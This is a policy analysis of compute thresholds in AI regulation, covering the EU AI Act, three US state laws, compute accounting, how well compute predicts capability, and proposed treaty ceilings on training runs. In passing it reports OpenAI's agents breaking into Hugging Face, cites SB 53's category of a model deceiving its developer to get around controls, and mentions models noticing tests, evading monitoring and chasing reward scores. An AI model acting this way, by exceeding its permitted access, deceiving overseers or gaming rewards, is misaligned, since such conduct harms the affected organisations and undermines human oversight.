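The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the changes include later deadlines for many "high-risk" systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, a separate category from models with systemic risk. The amendments rolled back nothing already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP had applied since August 2025, so it remains.

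The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, after they had already taken effect. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes this as the end of the grace period, which is true for new models, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

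### The three state laws

The other two states based their laws on California's. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Because integer operations count, a developer cannot stay under the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic.

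The law has two tiers. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. These large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use about every three months.

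Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. The framework can therefore cover a model long before its release, while the transparency report is due only at release. But the law does not set a safety standard that models must meet. The company writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking its commitments, so a vague framework gives the state less to enforce.

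The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage
- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or after the developer loses control of the model
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

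The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably not have qualified. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in the way the last item describes.

#### New York

According to JD Supra, the version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute for training frontier models. It also covered smaller models distilled from frontier models if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. The legislature then replaced the whole text with New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which uses California's definitions instead and drops the separate rule on distilled models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the new text also cut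 the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Outsiders can check a company's revenue more easily than its spending on compute, but a revenue test misses a start-up that has raised billions from investors and has few sales. Such a company would still have to produce transparency and incident reports if it trained a frontier model, but the main civil penalties in New York and Illinois apply only to large developers.

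New York kept some features that California lacks. The law firm Davis Polk points to the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the power of the state's Department of Financial Services to write further rules, though New York has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the department, naming their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the Act gives the department no grounds for refusing a properly completed statement. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a minor expense for a company with revenue above $500 million.

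#### Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act combines New York's 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement with protection for whistleblowers. Unlike the other two states, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they have complied with the law's safety and transparency duties.

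The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit tests whether the developer followed its framework and how good its internal controls are, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass. The framework duty also starts in January 2028, a year after the disclosure and whistleblower rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

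Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, describes the three states' laws as a de facto national framework, because any major developer will have users in all three states. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws.

The EU can impose much larger fines than New York or Illinois. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of €300 million, while either state can fine a developer at most $3 million for a single repeat violation. A large developer may worry more about bad publicity from a violation than about the state fine.

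### Federal policy

The threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about training runs above that threshold, describe how they protected the resulting models, and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The states kept the 10²⁶ threshold but not the separate one for biology.

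Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but gave no compute threshold. According to Mondaq, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The director can therefore consider capabilities that compute does not capture, but developers have no published number to check when planning a training run.

No federal law has replaced the state thresholds. All three states would let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, but Davis Polk found that no such rule existed when New York finished its law in March 2026. The Trump administration has threatened to sue states over AI laws it considers too onerous, so the thresholds could face a court challenge.

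### What counts toward the total

The state laws count the compute used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer. They do not mention synthetic data or distillation. The Commission's guidelines are far more detailed. They count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Compute used for | Does it count in the EU? |
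|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
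| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

Because of the exception for teacher models, a distilled model could fall below 10²⁵ FLOP even if its teacher was far above. Suppose a company trains a very large model, keeps it private and distills it into a small one for customers. The small model's total would include its own training and the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission could still designate the small model, or argue that both are versions of the same model, since its guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as a single model. In the three states, training the teacher could make the company a frontier developer, but it would not need a transparency report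 for the small model if that model stayed below 10²⁶ operations. New York's original rule on distilled models would have closed this gap.

### A worked example

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The company then spends half as much again on reinforcement learning:

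(1.2 × 10²⁵) + (0.6 × 10²⁵) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold, so the company must notify the Commission if it plans to offer the model in the EU. It should give notice before pre-training starts because it can foresee both stages. The Commission's 30% tolerance doesn't change the result, since an estimate of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could correspond to a true figure as low as 1.26 × 10²⁵, which is still above the threshold.

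The total is only 18% of 10²⁶, so it meets none of the state thresholds, and the state laws do not treat this model as a frontier model.

Reinforcement learning can determine whether a model crosses a compute threshold. With 14 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, pre-training would take 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Reinforcement learning that used half as much compute as pre-training would bring the total to 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it.

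#### When another company modifies the model

Suppose a second company takes the original 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP model and trains it further. The Commission treats the second company as the provider of a new model only if the further training uses more than a third of the original compute. A third is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the model on another 10 trillion tokens.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this. Training on 1 billion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the limit. If the second company used 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for a model with systemic risk. Its documentation and training data summary would have to cover only the changes it made.

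If the second company does not know how much compute the original took and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be over this limit but under the one based on the original model's actual compute. Companies that build on other developers' models therefore have a reason to want those developers to publish how much compute they used.

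The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third test, and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The rule assumes that a large amount of further training changes a model significantly. But fine-tuning far below the one-third threshold can also change a model significantly by removing its safeguards.

The state laws have no one-third rule. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet the 10²⁶ test. A company that briefly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside those two states' laws. Illinois left out that wording, so it is less clear whether its law covers such a company. A court could count the original developer's compute toward the company's total, though it would be odd to impose a frontier developer's duties on a company for briefly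 fine-tuning a model.

### How many models cross the lines

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that, as of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and two with more than 10²⁶. In July 2026, Mondaq still put the number above 10²⁶ at "only a handful".

Kumar and Manning expect both numbers to grow quickly. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% confidence interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). Mondaq cites other projections, from unnamed analysts, of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

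To make their forecast, Kumar and Manning first project how much compute the world will use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two earlier estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and they admit that the weights are subjective. They assume that 40% of the compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

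The laws may cover fewer models than these numbers suggest, because some models will be available only in China and others may be too specialised to count as general-purpose. The laws may also cover more, because the Epoch AI database that Kumar and Manning used includes only notable models and so misses some, especially well below the frontier. The state laws will affect far fewer companies than models, since one developer can release several models a year.

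A fixed compute threshold gradually covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In their median forecast, this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because a competitor might start a much larger run in the meantime.

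The EU's rebuttal procedure allows for some of this drift, but it handles one model at a time, so the Commission could face many more requests as the number of models above 10²⁵ grows. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that coverage. The state's recommendations of November 2026 also cover limits on AI research done by AI systems. Raising the thresholds would keep the number of covered models manageable, but rising algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower them.

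## How well training compute predicts dangerous capabilities

Every law that regulates models by their training compute is based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more likely to be dangerous. This assumption is accurate enough to separate a few rich companies from everyone else, but it is much less useful for telling one frontier model from another. The clearest evidence so far came in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which puts them below the threshold in all three state laws.

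### From compute to danger

The case for compute starts with scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. During pre-training, developers track a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, roughly:

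**L ≈ k × C^(−0.05)**

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The pattern is regular enough for developers to predict a large model's loss from smaller models before training it.

Lower loss usually brings new abilities. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of the company's models on text kept out of training. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in steps. OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8 and have strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. But Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator can use a scaling law to predict that a larger run will produce a better predictor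 of text, but not whether the model will be able to break into a company's network.

A model's danger also depends on how it tends to behave. Anthropic scores its models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. The larger models may just be better at noticing when they are being tested. If the improvement is real, though, extra compute makes a model more useful to an attacker but less likely to misbehave on its own.

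Training data matters too. A model trained on DNA sequences could be dangerous at a size that would be harmless in a chatbot, so President Biden's 2023 order set a much lower compute threshold for biological models.

Heim and Koessler defend training compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Large training runs are so expensive that a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without exempting them by name. The filter can safely catch some harmless models, because closer examination will clear them, but it fails if it misses dangerous ones, since nobody then examines them.

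### Earlier warnings

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters and came out about seven months earlier.

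The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in parameters, because Meta trained its model on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developer used only 3.5 trillion:

- Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10⁹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute. Part of Hooker's example is an argument against judging models by size, which no current law does, and Falcon was probably inefficient even for its time. Still, a fivefold reduction in compute can bring a model under a threshold. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

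California Governor Gavin Newsom raised similar doubts in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. According to a California Assembly committee, the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and he asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called compute the most attractive of the measures based on a developer's costs, but advised against relying on it alone for most purposes.

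Legislators then combined compute with revenue in SB 53. A California Assembly committee first added a revenue test of $100 million to spare small start-ups. Later amendments raised this to $500 million and removed foundation models below the compute threshold, according to an Assembly analysis. Both changes narrowed the bill. Adding a revenue test to a compute threshold can exempt a company from duties, but it cannot extend the law to a dangerous model trained with too little compute to meet the threshold. California acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

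### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took far less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, published the figure on 4 December 2026 and said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute Anthropic uses for training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

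Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same figure that day. The figure covers all of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic confirmed it includes post-training, so the company did not get below the threshold by leaving out reinforcement learning.

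However, the statement applies only to "most" models. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. If they did, the company's most capable models also used the most compute, and a 10²⁶ threshold would still cover them. It would miss slightly less capable models, though, including some that led the field when they came out.

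In California, a single model above 10²⁶ operations makes Anthropic a frontier developer, so it would still need a safety framework. But duties that concern a particular model, such as the transparency report, do not apply to its models below that threshold. McCandlish also cited California's finding that the 10²⁶ threshold had left some incidents out of scope, and IT之家 names the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one. A lower threshold alone would probably not have made OpenAI report that break-in, because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow.

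The disclosure also weakens the argument for using compute because outsiders can check it. Companies usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish concedes that publishing Anthropic's has a downside. If outside observers overestimated the compute of one of the most closely watched AI companies, a regulator can't expect to estimate compute well without access to company records or help from cloud providers.

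#### Anthropic's proposal of 10²⁵

Anthropic called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers, which matches the EU's figure. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, although it cannot see their data.

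The added regulatory burden looks modest. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028, the lower threshold would cover roughly twice as many models as the higher one. If legislators kept the revenue test, many of the extra models would come from companies that already have a safety framework and a compliance team. How long the lower threshold would stay useful depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

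### How capability separates from counted compute

#### Better algorithms

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, compared language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). At that rate, efficiency nearly triples each year.

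Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency grows by a factor of *r* each year, the time until the same capability takes only 10²⁵ FLOP is:

**years = ln 10 ÷ ln r**

With *r* = 3, this gives 2.303 ÷ 1.099, or about 2.1 years. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year, which would shorten the time to 1.7 years.

Progress has sped up since then. METR evaluates AI models for serious risks and had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If efficiency,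 which had been tripling each year, has sped up by the same factor, the threshold becomes outdated much sooner.

| Pace of efficiency gains | Yearly gain | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly tripling | 3× | 2.1 years |
| 1.3 times as fast (METR's low end) | 4.2× | 1.6 years |
| Twice as fast (METR's central estimate) | 9× | 1.05 years |
| 3 times as fast (METR's high end) | 27× | 8 months |

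The last three rows are rough. METR estimated the growth of capabilities, and part of that growth comes from using more compute, so efficiency may have sped up less. But progress was already faster in METR's comparison period than in the years used to calculate the tripling figure. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, which would still be most of it.

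Cutting the state threshold to 10²⁵ would therefore offset about two years of progress at the old rate, or one year at twice that rate. California's yearly review of its definitions could keep up with the first rate but would have difficulty keeping up with the second, because the legislature must act on any recommendation. A ceiling would also become less effective as progress continued, so its designers would have to lower it over time.

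#### Distillation

A developer can train a very large model and use it mainly to improve a smaller one. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts a 2024 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that Anthropic kept its finished Claude 3.5 Opus private and used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers. Companies have a good commercial reason to do this even without regulation, because large models are expensive to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its earlier Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

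When a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs, its compute count can be much lower than the compute that produced its abilities, because even the EU's detailed rules don't count the compute used to train the teacher.

The best recent evidence of how much distillation helps is the gap between Chinese and American developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely after American ones. Following closely therefore saves them about 7 months. Distillation accounts for at most that much, because the 7 months also include gains from reusing methods that American companies have proven, buying similar training tasks and sometimes stealing secrets.

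#### Reinforcement learning

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published enough data to separate the effects of pre-training from those of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the pre-training loss of several models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one number. IT之家 gives these results for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
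|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 far more capable. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

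These comparisons are imperfect because the evaluators did not test every model under the same settings. The comparisons also leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning, so they cannot show whether capability rose faster than total compute. The laws do count this compute, and a full count would reflect at least some of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Under a rule that covered only pre-training, the two models would look almost the same.

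Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Yet GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If GPT-5 had followed the earlier trend in pre-training compute, it would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP.

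Some of this separation may have been temporary. Transformer attributed it partly to a chip shortage and partly to the discovery of cheaper ways to improve a model, and expected large pre-training runs to return. Something like that has happened. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Capability gains did not speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why.

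#### Inference

A finished model can perform better if it uses more compute on each answer. It can write a longer chain of thought, or make many attempts and keep the best one. This extra compute doesn't count toward a training threshold, so a model's legal status is the same however much it uses. Early in 2025, Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws around larger pre-training runs just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference.

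How far extra compute per answer can substitute for training compute varies by task. Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) estimated that, where the right techniques were available, using 10 to 100 times more compute per answer could substitute for a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. On such tasks, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of o3 on abstract puzzles. The model scored 75.7% in a lower-compute setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Both results predate the current generation of models, which developers train to reason for longer, so they are a weak guide to the effect in 2026.

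Cost limits this route to some extent. Someone sending millions of scam messages cannot afford to spend 100 times more on each one, but an attacker with a single valuable target might be able to.

### Other triggers

A regulator could use something other than compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The 2025 California report compared several options on criteria including how easy they are to measure and when they can be known.

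| Trigger | Accuracy as a sign of danger | Ease of measurement | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Rough, and worse each year if the number is fixed | Easy for the developer, hard for outsiders | Yes, as an estimate |
| Training cost | Rough, and worse each year | Fairly easy, but depends on accounting | Yes, as an estimate |
| Pre-training loss | Reflects better algorithms, but misses reinforcement learning | Easy within a company, hard to compare between companies | Only as a forecast |
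| Capability tests | The most direct | Hard, and tests can miss abilities | No |
| Company revenue | Poor | Easy | Yes |
| Research spending | Rough, and only for the company as a whole | Fairly easy, but depends on accounting | Yes |
| Number of users | Measures reach more than danger | Easy for an online service, hard for open-weight models | No |

Training cost is closely tied to compute. Running at half its peak speed, an H100 chip would need about 56 million hours to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $112 million, close to SB 1047's limit of $100 million. But a fixed dollar limit weakens faster than a fixed FLOP limit. Better algorithms weaken both by getting more out of each operation, and as chips get cheaper, the same money also buys more operations.

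In November 2026, Pachocki proposed loss as an alternative, with companies adopting common limits based on loss and other measurements and not crossing a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a company improves its pre-training algorithms, even if the company uses no more chips. Zvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers loss for this reason. However, companies measure loss on different text and split that text into tokens differently, so regulators could not directly compare their results.

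Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but does not want loss to be the only limit. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing the task. IT之家 reports that Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. The combination is more informative than any single measure, but it gives developers much less certainty in advance than a limit in FLOP.

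Capability tests are in principle the most accurate trigger for regulation because they measure the dangerous ability directly, but a rule that applied only after the test results were in would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Testing snapshots during training gives some warning. Developers still need safeguards in place before the first test, so regulators need a criterion other than test results for deciding which developers must have them.

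Regulators could also set thresholds for companies, based on revenue or research spending. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor indicator of danger. Research spending seems better because it includes the experiments that produce better algorithms. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that these experiments can cost far more than the final training run, so a spending threshold would still cover a company that trained a very capable model in a small final run. However, it would not identify which of the company's models deserved attention, and companies and regulators can disagree about what counts as AI research.

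The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, lists several such measures, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP. A separate requirement concerns the capabilities of the company's systems.

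The number of users is the weakest trigger for regulating these dangers. It makes sense for harms that grow with a model's audience, such as bad medical advice, and the EU's AI Act lists it among the criteria the Commission can consider when designating a model. But it would miss models used internally, including the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack.

Which models a law covers depends on both the triggers it uses and how it combines them. Unlike SB 53, a law that applied to large developers if a model had high training compute or did well on capability tests would cover the Claude models that now fall below the compute threshold. The EU comes closer to this because the Commission can designate models below the EU's threshold.

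California may stop relying on compute for its basic rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for state safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These standards would cover capable models trained with too little compute to meet a threshold. They would also apply to the small developers that a high compute threshold was meant to exempt, so their cost would depend heavily on how much testing the state required of a company with ten employees.

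## Proposals for a ceiling on training compute

A compute ceiling would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, whereas the thresholds in current law only add duties. No law in force sets such a ceiling. A ceiling rules out a model before anyone can test whether it is harmless, so its merits depend almost entirely on where the limit is set, and the limits in published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

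### The main designs

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty with two compute thresholds. States would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, both military and civilian. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security rules and outside audits. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they take. Its members would review the thresholds at least once a year, and Miotti expects the thresholds to fall as algorithms improve. An international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build and run such systems safely. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, suggest starting with national limits in the United States and the United Kingdom. The first country to adopt the scheme would then draft a treaty for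 the others.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight more recent proposals and list a ceiling for four of them:

- *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre
- *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti wrote with several others
- a plan for a "Compute Pause Button" by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*
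- a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*

Another proposed treaty, by Tolga Bilge, would let only a joint international laboratory train the larger models (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025).

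| Proposal | Forbidden | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Bilge's treaty | Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²³ FLOP, only in the joint laboratory |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with a licence |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, with a licence |
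| The Pause Button plan | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | No figure listed |
| The MIRI agreement | Above 10²⁴ FLOP for training, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, and all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |

Koopmanschap and Barten label *A Narrow Path* "Miotti", so a reader could mistake its limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for the one in his 2023 treaty, which was a thousand times lower. Their figure for the Pause Button plan is also doubtful, because when discussing thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example from other proposals, where crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so he may know that the group intended a ban at that level.

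Aguirre's hardware limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s equals about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. He also counts training compute more broadly than the EU does. If another AI model wrote some of the training data, he would include the compute behind that model too, and continue back through earlier models until a person had significantly changed the material. A distilled model's total would then include its teacher's compute, which the EU's count leaves out.

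A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would stop very little at present, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than a tenth of that. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level above which the EU presumes systemic risk, would stop almost all frontier development.

### The MIRI agreement

The MIRI draft is a complete agreement, with articles on subjects ranging from chip factories to withdrawal. It begins with a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could add members later, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would run the system day to day. In an emergency, its director could change the compute limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days without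 the council's approval. Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because members would refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders.

The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, mainly to stop developers from greatly improving existing models. Any further training of a model from before the agreement counts as post-training, whatever the method.

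Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal under supervision. Before starting, the developer would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. Under the article, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The commentary on the article describes a lighter system for the same runs, with reporting but no approval. The difference matters because these runs can be cheap. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000. Under the stricter version, a university would need officials from two governments on site to run that experiment. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

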